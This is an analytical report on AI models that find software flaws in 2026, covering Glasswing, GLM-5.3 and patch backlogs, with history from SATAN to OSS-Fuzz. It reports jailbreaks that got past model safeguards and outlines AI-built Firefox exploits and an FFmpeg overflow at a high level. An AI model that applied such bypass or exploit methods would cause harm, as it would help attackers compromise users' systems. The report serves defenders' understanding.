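Anthropic was among the first to release such a model to the public. On 28 May it said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and planned to release Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough. It released Fable 5 a week later, and the reported jailbreak led the US government to intervene within three days. Defenders' lead over anyone who could repeat that jailbreak had lasted about two months. Also in June, OpenAI made its restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, and Axios reported that it outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

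Open-weight models took longer. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench and never ran an attacker's code, which the leading models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. It completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview that spring. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

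The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. In a two-week access programme like this, defenders working at the pace in the worked example would find about 14% of the flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploits.

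Anthropic researchers thought GLM-5.3 had ended the head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this comparison. But in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who generally defends open models, also thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold.

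Z.ai says GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3's score is close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though scores vary with the set-up. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4 in one government test and 24.4 in another.

Other results suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. The research group Epoch AI combines several hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security firm Irregular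 found GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was a record for an open model, but GLM-5.3 did not complete the other ten.

If GLM-5.3 counts as comparable, the lead over anyone able to download a model ended around 28 August. That is near the early end of the range implied by AISI's tests and before every other date in the table. If Epoch AI's index is the better guide, adding its lag to April gives October or November, which fits most of the forecasts. The August date seems better supported for building exploits, since Anthropic and Lambert reached the same view despite being on opposite sides of the debate about open models. There is less evidence for finding flaws, although GLM-5.3 found more flaws than any of the other 23 models that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested.

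Anthropic's forecast was too long for the event that mattered most to defenders, the first time a company published such a model's weights, because attackers needed only one to do so. It could still prove right about when many companies will have such models. IAPS also expected an earlier step to take longer than it did. It predicted that adversaries would match Opus 4.6 by September, but by CAISI's measure GLM-5.2 had done so in June.

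Open models also cost less to run. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, and so may not need the best model.

### Whether attackers have used AI to find new flaws

By the end of November 2026, there was little public evidence that attackers had used AI to find unknown flaws, although they were clearly using it for other work. In early 2026 a single attacker used AI against nine Mexican government organisations and compromised hundreds of servers in under two months. According to IAPS, the attacker automated reconnaissance, exploit adaptation and data theft, none of which requires finding a new flaw. In August Axios reported an attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

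About a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed, and that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". A run of critical disclosures that people called Black October followed, including PHP2Shell and flaws in GitLab, a service where programmers store code. Lambert then largely stood by the argument, but nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly period of repairs. The October disclosures are better evidence that many people can now find serious flaws than that criminals found them first.

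Attackers may also be finding flaws that nobody else has noticed yet. The catalogues that Mosk used to study attacks record when the public learned that a flaw was under attack, which can be long after the attack began. Even a captured exploit may not show whether a person or a model found the flaw it uses. Google's count of exploited flaws ended in August, just as GLM-5.3's weights came out, so it can't show what attackers did with the weights.

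In an experiment at Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*) used GLM-5.3 to build web pages that could steal files from people who visited them with Firefox. The model started from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The attacks worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October and cost about $1,000 each in computing. For the most recent versions, the model also needed a separate flaw that nobody had published.

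The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preparation. They spent about as much on Chrome but failed to break in. They thought a stronger open model might succeed, and expected Moonshot to publish the weights of one candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November.

### The lead and the 135-day clock

Under the disclosure rules that applied in April, the 90 days for a patch and the wait of about 45 days before publication could add up to 135 days. GLM-5.3's weights were released around 28 August, 143 days after Glasswing was announced on 7 April. If a maintainer used the full 90 days, a flaw had to be reported by 15 April for the process to finish before attackers could download the model. For a flaw reported on 22 May, the process would have finished on 4 October.

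Many repairs were faster. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. At that pace, a flaw reported as late as 30 June could have been patched and gone through a 45-day wait in time. But by May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average probably reflected the easier cases. Members repairing their own products did not have to wait for an outside maintainer.

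The length of the lead also depended on when a defender joined. The launch partners who started before the announcement probably had a lead of about five and a half months. The 150 organisations that Anthropic announced on 2 June had at most 87 days. ENISA joined only after GLM-5.3 was public, but the model it could use, Mythos 5, was still well ahead of any open model at building exploits.

Newer models can renew a lead in this way, but only for flaws that older models would miss. If each lead lasts about as long as this one did, Anthropic's new deadlines will help by cutting the whole process to 60 days for a serious flaw. With a 143-day lead, the process could finish before the lead ends for serious flaws reported in the first 83 days, instead of only the first eight.

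## Whether fixes reach users before the lead ends

Shorter deadlines help only if maintainers can meet them and users install the patches. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, Anthropic's models had reported some 26,000 suspected flaws, and open-source maintainers had patched about 420 of the flaws the models had found in their code. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026), recorded both figures from Anthropic's website in early September.

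### From suspected flaw to patch

In May Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and as serious as rated. If the rest were similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 were real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had yet to send another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

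Anthropic's dashboard counts flaws of every severity. The May figures below for reports and patches are preserved in a message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
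| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in the 23 weeks between these dates, or about 23 a week, while the models added about 640 suspected flaws a week. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the flaws they already know about. The real wait should be shorter, because some reports are false alarms and maintainers will decide that others aren't worth fixing.

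A large part of the delay comes before maintainers are told about a flaw. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers. Some of the other 4,100 or so were already known, and Anthropic says it has held back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. It also considers how many reports a maintainer already has.

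Waiting sometimes makes the report pointless. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

### VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes

In November VulnCheck published a count of 217 fixed flaws, far below the dashboard's 629. Garrity took the count from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 findings. The total was only 15 higher than in September, and he wrote that this looked like "a staggering failure".

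Garrity described those findings as public, but for most of them the ledger shows little more than a hash. A hash is a string of characters computed from the details of a finding. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown of the entries:

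- 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked fixed
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn
- 217 fixed
- 193 not yet reported

The ledger's reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, nearly the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports, so the two seem to cover the same reports but differ on which ones maintainers have fixed. The ledger is probably out of date, because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and keeps a flaw's identity secret until its disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after the patch. Between September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes while the dashboard's count rose by 208. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger without reviewing it properly. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's questions when the article appeared, so the reason for the gap is uncertain.

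Even 629 may be too low, because some maintainers ship a fix without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the fix by searching the project's code with Claude. But if the true number were twice as high, maintainers would still have patched only a quarter of the flaws reported to them. Garrity is right that Anthropic finds flaws far faster than anyone fixes them, even though 217 is a poor measure of the difference.

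Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed findings are real, because the ledger has so many duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a duplicate is a bug that Anthropic itself listed twice. Duplicates are therefore not evidence of false alarms or of outsiders finding the same flaws. However, the 94.2% includes known flaws and flaws that nobody will fix, so it is higher than the share of reports that lead to a useful repair.

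The severity ratings are less reliable. Among published flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would treat almost every flaw as urgent and have no good way to decide which to fix first.

Garrity had credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by November in his own wider count, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks on only two. He takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But we would also expect few attacks if users had installed the fixes in time, and the count leaves out flaws that Glasswing's members fixed in their own products without crediting Anthropic.

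### The 129,000 flaws that members reported

Those members account for far more flaws. In October, Anthropic said Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported this figure as more than 100,000. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code had produced another 5,500 verified flaws by October. Only the 5,500 correspond to the flaws on the dashboard, about 6,000 of which the firms had confirmed by early November.

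The 129,000 flaws come from a survey of some of Glasswing's partners and are probably mostly in the partners' own code. Partners and reviewers had so far rated more than 33,000 of all the verified flaws, about a quarter, as high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare reported a similar share in May, when it had rated 400 of the 2,000 bugs it had found, or a fifth, that seriously. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because many partners are missing from the survey. That is a guess, since the partners who answered may have found more flaws than those who didn't.

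Outsiders can't check the survey the way they can check the ledger, and the announcement didn't include the number of fixes. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) launched a wider security effort called the Cyber Mission and conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

Companies can repair their own code without asking anyone. Anthropic says that in the first three weeks of Claude Security, business customers used an older public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 700 a week, 30 times the rate at which open-source maintainers patched the flaws on the dashboard. The comparison is rough because the customers chose which flaws to fix and may have fixed many easy ones. But a company that scans its own program can give the result to an engineer who knows the code and is paid to work on it. For an open-source library, Anthropic has to confirm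 the flaw, report it to a maintainer it doesn't know, and wait for a patch.

### Why open-source maintainers fall behind

Until early 2026, maintainers mostly complained that AI tools sent them nonsense. That has changed, at least for curl. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that invented reports had almost disappeared since the spring and that almost all of the hundreds of recent reports were accurate, though much too long. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, that AI reports were "appalling" 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as human reports and sometimes better. A report with a working exploit saves the most time, because an engineer can confirm the flaw immediately.

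Good reports are harder to deal with in one respect, because a maintainer can't throw them away. In October curl was receiving about ten a day, and Stenberg spent most of a week sorting them, according to his weekly email of 24 October 2026. Curl's maintainers had considered dismissing every low-severity flaw but decided against it. The CVE system has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to issue an identifier for a real vulnerability, somebody else will. Each identifier also makes work for everyone who uses curl and has to decide whether to update.

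Many of the reported flaws appear only when a program combines curl's options in ways that nobody is likely to use. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explained that AI models can try an almost infinite number of such combinations. He described all the key maintainers as overloaded and expected the heavy flow of reports to last for months. Some maintainers of other projects had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

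OSS-Scanner speeds up reporting by skipping human review, which leaves maintainers to check the reports. VulnCheck cited an interim count in which curl had rejected 19 of the first 34 reports it published from the service. In the final count, curl accepted five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, and 80% were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports it had received earlier in the year. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it would have accepted more of the reports a few months earlier.

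Results for serious flaws look much better. Anthropic had professional testers assess 97 findings from 48 projects that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Pogorelec reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings, and one was wrong. Anthropic published this test of its own product. The results don't contradict curl's experience, because the scanner had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings low and the other medium. A maintainer with little time could reasonably ask for only the serious findings.

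The service will not help the projects that are furthest behind. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service's unreviewed findings carry no 90-day deadline, which eases the burden on maintainers but also removes the pressure to fix anything. Projects that can't keep up must rely on the slower reviewed reports, which Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to send.

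Anthropic also added to the load by sending some bugs more than once. According to Poireault, it said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports directly to maintainers who had asked for everything. The November total was lower, at 3,225, because Anthropic says it stopped counting the many reports that turned out to duplicate its other findings. Maintainers presumably still had to read the duplicates.

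### From a published patch to an installed one

As vendors fix more flaws, their customers have more patches to install. In May Anthropic noted that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its releases to keep growing. A company that tests each update before installing it now has more to test and less time to do it.

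Users have less time to install a fix because attackers study patches. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, see which lines changed, and work out what kind of input the old version mishandled. With open-source software, the change is often visible before the update ships, as in Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox. AI has cut this work from days or weeks to hours, as the PaperCut campaign showed.

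A patch can also lead people to other flaws. When curl announces fixes, Stenberg says, "an army of AI-using researchers" immediately searches for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. Attackers can do the same. Murphy and Stone predicted in 2025 that attackers would use AI to build several exploits for the same target, so that a single patch would no longer keep them out.

Organisations were too slow even when attackers took months. Murphy and Stone describe two attacks from 2017:

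- **WannaCry** locked the files on hundreds of thousands of Windows computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released the patch about two months before the attack began.
- **Equifax**, an American credit agency, lost records on about 148 million people through a flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building websites. Apache announced the flaw on 6 March. Equifax's staff began patching at once and finished within days, but they missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May, and Equifax didn't notice until the end of July.

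Equifax had security staff, a warning from the US government and a working patch, but it lacked a reliable list of the software it was running. Its policy relied on employees to know which versions were on which machines, and an audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching tools. Early access to an AI model would not have helped, because the flaw was already public.

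Murphy and Stone call such organisations "trailing-edge". They run old or custom-built software, have few security staff and install patches late. Many escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. As AI reduces the effort each attack takes, attackers can go after the rest. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Some of the others may update automatically without a policy, but even a business that takes the full two weeks is slower than an attacker who needs a day.

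More recent evidence points to longer delays. In October 2026 the credit-rating company Moody's found that flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine. An organisation that takes three months to install a patch would have needed it by about 28 May to be protected before GLM-5.3's weights were released. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found, so such an organisation could have got little protection from Anthropic's open-source work before the lead ended. Someone whose software updates itself within a few days could have had most of the 420 or so patches that were ready by late August.

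Other machines may never get the fix. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. WolfSSL's maintainers patched the library, but a router or factory controller that contains the old version stays vulnerable until its manufacturer releases an update with the patch and the owner installs it. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or no longer supports the model, the owner gets no update, while attackers can use the published patch to find the flaw.

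### Ways to speed up repairs

AI models can both find flaws and write patches. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, teams' automatic systems tried to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, or about four in five of those they found. If models can patch this well, writing the patch is probably not what delays fixes for most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard.

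A contest leaves out the slower parts of the work, though. The organisers could score a patch with their own tests, while a maintainer has to decide whether it will break something for users and whether the project can maintain it for years. OSS-Scanner sent curl one dangerous patch, and The Hacker News cites research by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. For now a person has to read each patch, so AI patches save the most time in projects that have good tests and an available reviewer.

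Money could pay for more reviewers. Project Glasswing launched with $4 million in cash for open-source organisations, which is less than $6,000 for each of the 680 projects that have since received reports. The money did not go to those projects in equal shares, but it was small next to the work. Anthropic also partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort reports. More patches followed, but maintainers also had more time and more reports, so the totals can't show whether the money helped.

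On 26 October, curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public, in another attempt to find more help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws. The policy seems to have brought in help. In his weekly email of 21 November 2026, Stenberg wrote that more than 200 people had contributed code that year, a record, and that volunteers were picking up newly posted bugs and returning with fixes. New vulnerability reports had fallen to eight that week, none of which curl confirmed, though some of the fall may be because people were now filing more of their AI findings as ordinary bugs. Stenberg was also spending more time reviewing other people's work. A library with one maintainer and few users who can program would probably attract much less help.

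Finders can also send their reports in stages. If a project can fix only ten flaws a month, sending it a hundred at once doesn't get more of them fixed, and it leaves the maintainers with a long list to sort and keep secret. Sending the worst ten first would protect users better. But this depends on severity ratings that maintainers often disagree with, and it hides how much help the project needs. It also conflicts with the shorter deadlines that Anthropic and Project Zero have announced. Maintainers can't begin a repair while Anthropic holds the report, which is dangerous if attackers are about to find the same flaw.

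A patch protects users only once it is installed. A hospital or power company may reasonably refuse automatic updates, since a faulty one could stop a machine that people depend on. For these organisations, Anthropic recommends older precautions that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as secure default settings, detailed logs and a second proof of identity at login. In the British survey, only 40% of businesses had adopted a second proof of identity.

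## What earlier search tools did for defenders and attackers

People have long feared that new search tools would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues argue from history that defenders should win in the end, because most security tools have "historically benefitted defenders more than attackers". Their example is fuzzing. When people first used fuzzers on a large scale, others worried that attackers would find flaws faster. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers did, but defenders now depend on fuzzers such as AFL. Carlini and colleagues give no figures for either side.

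Six earlier tools allow a rough check of what first access does for defenders. Anyone could get SATAN and AFL, while Microsoft kept SAGE to itself. Coverity and Google's OSS-Fuzz searched open-source code and sent the results privately to its maintainers, and Google's syzbot publicly posts what it finds. Defenders can therefore get a head start with a tool or only with its findings. Outsiders couldn't run SAGE, but an attacker could run much the same fuzzers as OSS-Fuzz and lacked only its private reports.

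### SATAN and the warnings of 1995

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, to test other computers over the Internet. The user chose a machine or a whole network in a web browser and picked a light, normal or heavy scan. According to *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995), a light scan listed the machines and some of their services. A normal scan connected to services such as mail and file transfer to work out which weaknesses they might have. A heavy scan also checked for several known mistakes, such as a public folder that strangers could write to. SATAN then explained each weakness and how to remove it.

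SATAN scanned installed systems for known weaknesses, not code for new flaws. Its history is therefore better evidence of whether owners fix the weaknesses they are told about than of who finds a flaw first.

On 5 April 1995, the day SATAN was released, The Independent warned that it would give malicious hackers enormous power, and repeated an industry newspaper's comparison of the release to posting assault rifles to 5,000 random homes. The security expert Donn Parker, who wanted controlled distribution, thought the Internet was about to be wrecked. Farmer also expected some people to suffer serious damage, but believed that administrators would fix their systems only if they could see what was wrong. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), sponsored by a free-speech organisation, reports these views and compares the episode with the restrictions on Mythos.

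Defenders got a short head start with SATAN. The Dutch response team CERT-NL (1995) wrote that it and many others had been testing the tool for a few weeks. The main American team, the CERT Coordination Center, examined a test version and published its advice, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two days before the release. It was concerned that an easy tool would put unpatched sites at greater risk, even though the flaws were old. By 7 April the US Energy Department's response team had written Courtney, a program that reported anyone scanning a network with SATAN. But Farmer told the New York Times that Kevin Mitnick, the best-known hacker of the time, had stolen a copy before the release.

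People downloaded SATAN more than 10,000 times within weeks, and the predicted disaster did not follow. Two days after the release, Klaus (1995) joked in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* that the Internet had survived the hordes. Klaus, who made a rival scanner, ISS, doubted that intruders would want SATAN. It needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot in 1995, so an administrator would notice an intruder running it on a hijacked machine. A month after the release, Parker conceded that the dire predictions had not yet come true.

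Reports of break-ins also suggest that SATAN did not cause a wave of serious attacks. Howard's *Security Incidents on the Internet* (1998) studied 4,299 incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center from 1989 to 1995. The number of incidents rose 41% to 62% a year until 1994, then fell slightly in 1995. Howard calculated that victims had reported nearly all severe incidents, so a wave of serious SATAN break-ins should have been visible. Many small ones could have gone unnoticed, because military tests suggested that victims reported somewhere between one attack in eight and one in 140, and only 18% of the incident records mentioned any tool.

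SATAN may have done little harm because attackers already knew what they could learn from it. Venema and Farmer said so when they released it, and added that intruders had far more capable tools. Howard's records support them. Sendmail, a mail program SATAN checked, came up in 10% of the incidents. Two other weaknesses SATAN checked for, an insecure file-transfer service and computers that let certain other machines in without a password, each came up in about 6%.

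It is less clear that SATAN helped defenders much. In November and December 1996, about 20 months after its release, Farmer used it to survey about 2,200 computers. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reports that nearly two-thirds of the prominent ones, which ran websites for such organizations as banks, newspapers and federal institutions, had potentially serious vulnerabilities. That was about twice the rate among computers picked at random. Four of the five types of site had rates between 61% and 69% (Farmer, *Conclusions and Recommendations*).

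Farmer did not break into any of the systems he scanned, so some of these weaknesses may not have been usable. There is also no matching survey from before the release to show whether SATAN had improved security. But a free tool that explained each repair had clearly not been enough to get the repairs made. Few owners seem to have been watching for scans. Farmer's *Testing methodology* reports that the scans left traces that Courtney or similar programs would have caught, yet only three people wrote to ask about them.

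CERT Coordination Center's *New Tools Used For Widespread Scans* (July 1998) warned that intruders were widely using a scanner released only the week before. It checked networks for many different vulnerabilities, much as SATAN did, but CERT called it an "intruder tool". Such labels can bias the historical claim, because if people stop calling a program a security tool once intruders adopt it, the programs that keep the name will look good for defenders regardless of the full record.

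### SAGE, the fuzzer that Microsoft kept

SAGE is closer to a Mythos-class model, because it found unknown flaws and only one company had it. Microsoft's researchers built it to deal with a weakness of ordinary fuzzers. Suppose a program takes a number, adds 3 and crashes if the result is 13. A fuzzer that tries random 32-bit numbers has one chance in about 4.3 billion of hitting the right one. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, explain how SAGE finds it in two attempts:

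1. SAGE runs the program with any number, say 0, and records the condition that led it past the crash: the input plus 3 did not equal 13.
2. It reverses the condition and has an equation solver find a number that satisfies it.
3. It runs the program again with the solver's answer, 10, and the program crashes.

Real programs contain huge numbers of such conditions. In one run on a large Office application, SAGE produced 2,980 new test files from a single 47-kilobyte file in about an hour of computing.

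*Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008), which presented SAGE's first results, reported more than 30 new bugs in shipped Windows applications, several of them potentially exploitable. Microsoft then ran SAGE around the clock against hundreds of applications, using about 200 machines a day by the time of the later paper. Bounimova and colleagues put the total at more than 500 machine-years by 2013. No manager ordered the product teams to use SAGE, so the researchers had to persuade them by finding serious bugs that other fuzzers had missed.

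During the development of Windows 7, the fuzzer SAGE found about a third of all the bugs that Microsoft discovered by fuzzing files. Testers usually ran it last, after static analysis and ordinary fuzzing had missed those bugs. Without SAGE, the bugs would have remained unless later testing had found them. The figure comes from SAGE's developers, and it doesn't show how many bugs SAGE found or how many of them an attacker could have used.

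SAGE might have let Microsoft fix one serious Windows flaw before attack code for it appeared. In December 2006 an outside researcher, Alex Sotirov, told Microsoft about a flaw in the code that displays animated cursors. Attack code later appeared in public, and Microsoft issued an emergency patch on 3 April 2007. The company had fuzzed that code extensively without finding the flaw, and its static analysers could not have found it without raising too many false alarms. *SAGE*, a 2012 article, reports that the tool started from an ordinary cursor file and produced a crash from the same flaw after 7 hours and 36 minutes on one processor core. The testers already knew which part of Windows to test, but the run was short enough that Microsoft could have tested many such parts.

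Microsoft's main advantage was probably that it could fix bugs in Windows 7 before selling it. Nobody had to install a patch, and attackers had no patch to study. In Rescorla's terms, the repair avoided *C*pub altogether. A Glasswing member has the same advantage when it searches its unreleased code, but not when it repairs software already on customers' machines. Keeping SAGE private probably mattered less, because the researchers published the method in 2008 and a capable attacker could have built a similar tool, though whether anyone did is unknown. The slides in VDA Labs' *Using Next Generation Fuzzing* (2019) also link SAGE to MSRD, a testing service that Microsoft later offered to others.

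### Coverity's scans of open-source code

In January 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security hired Coverity to use its static analyser to look for mistakes in open-source software. Washington Technology's *Open-source software bug hunt results released* (2006) reports a three-year grant of $1.2 million, shared with Stanford University and the security firm Symantec. SC Media's *DHS-funded project uncovers open-source flaws* puts the funding for Coverity's programme at $300,000, which may have been the company's share of the grant.

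Coverity sold its tool to businesses, so maintainers had no head start with it, but they did get the findings first. The company published the number of defects in each project, but only a project's approved developers could see where the defects were, through a private website. The first survey covered 32 projects and found an average of 0.434 defects per thousand lines of code, according to LWN's *Coverity releases first defect survey results*. Coverity's 2008 report put false alarms below 14%.

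Developers responded quickly, fixing 6,000 defects in the first year, or about 16 a day, according to a company announcement in Linuxlookup's *Critical Open Source Software Projects Receive 6,000 Bug Fixes in First Year*. InternetNews' *Homeland Security Helps Reduce Open Source Flaws* reported that after a little over two years the total had passed 8,500 and the number of defects per line had fallen by 16% across 250 projects. Even if the whole $1.2 million is counted, each defect removed cost about $140, not including the developers' work.

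After the 16% fall, there were also still about five defects for every six at the start, because developers had either left old ones unfixed or added new ones. Fixing seems to have slowed too. Linux Magazine's *Coverity Finds Fewer Defects in Open Source Software* (2009) cites about 11,000 defects. If that is a running total of fixes, developers fixed 6,000 in the first year and then roughly 2,500 in each of the next two periods of a year or more, even though Coverity was scanning several times as many projects. They may have fixed the easy defects first, or lost interest.

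Within months of the first results, the rival company Klocwork ran its own analyser on three open-source programs and announced hundreds of defects and vulnerabilities, including some that the government's scans had missed (InternetNews, *Finding Open Source Bugs Like Klocwork*, 2006). At least one vendor of the software disputed this. If Klocwork was right, an attacker could have bought a different analyser and found flaws missing from Coverity's private reports. The study of 24 AI models found the same kind of gap between tools.

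Most of Coverity's "defects" were not proven vulnerabilities, so the totals can't be compared with the flaws that Anthropic reports. Nobody published a count of attacks that used these defects, before or after the fixes, and the scans don't show how many break-ins the fixes prevented. They do show that maintainers will repair thousands of mistakes if somebody pays for the search and the reports are mostly right.

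The work continued after the grant ended. By the time Coverity published its *2011 Open Source Integrity Report* (2011), the company owned and managed the scans itself and had worked with more than 300 projects, including Linux, PHP and Firefox.

### AFL, and OSS-Fuzz with Google's money behind it

Michał Zalewski, a security engineer at Google, released the bug-finding tool AFL as a free public download in November 2013, so attackers and defenders got it on the same day. In autumn 2014, attackers were exploiting Shellshock, a flaw in Bash, the program that carries out typed commands on many Linux machines. Zalewski ran AFL on the same part of Bash and found two more flaws that the first patches had not fixed. Many other researchers reported flaws they had found with AFL, but attackers do not publish the flaws they find, so nobody can compare how much each side gained.

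In December 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a service that used AFL and other fuzzers. A project's developers write a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to their code, and Google runs it continuously on its machines. When the code crashes, the service sends the developers a private report with the input that caused the crash. It later reruns that input to check that the fix works. Google publishes the report after a deadline, normally 90 days, even if there is no fix.

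By August 2023, according to Google, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects, or about 125 a month over nearly seven years. Open-source maintainers patched the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard at a fairly similar rate, roughly 90 a month, between April and November 2026. But projects join OSS-Fuzz by choice and do some work to set it up, so their developers presumably want the reports and have time for them. Many of the projects on Anthropic's list never asked anyone to search their code.

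A crash is also easier to deal with than most reports from an AI model. Developers can reproduce it at once and confirm the fix automatically. With a report from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a person often has to decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability, as curl's maintainers found. Google could automate reporting partly because the bugs fuzzers find are indisputable.

Years of steady fuzzing still left many bugs for a better tool to find. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, making one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where input enters the code. Carlini and colleagues grade the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. The older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful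 at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, all in fully patched programs.

A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg shows why fuzzers miss some vulnerabilities. FFmpeg splits each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table can only hold numbers up to 65,535, and FFmpeg uses 65,535 to mark parts that belong to no slice. Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices, so no slice gets that number. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one has the same number as the marker, and FFmpeg writes data outside the memory it should be using. The random changes fuzzers make to test files almost never produce such a frame.

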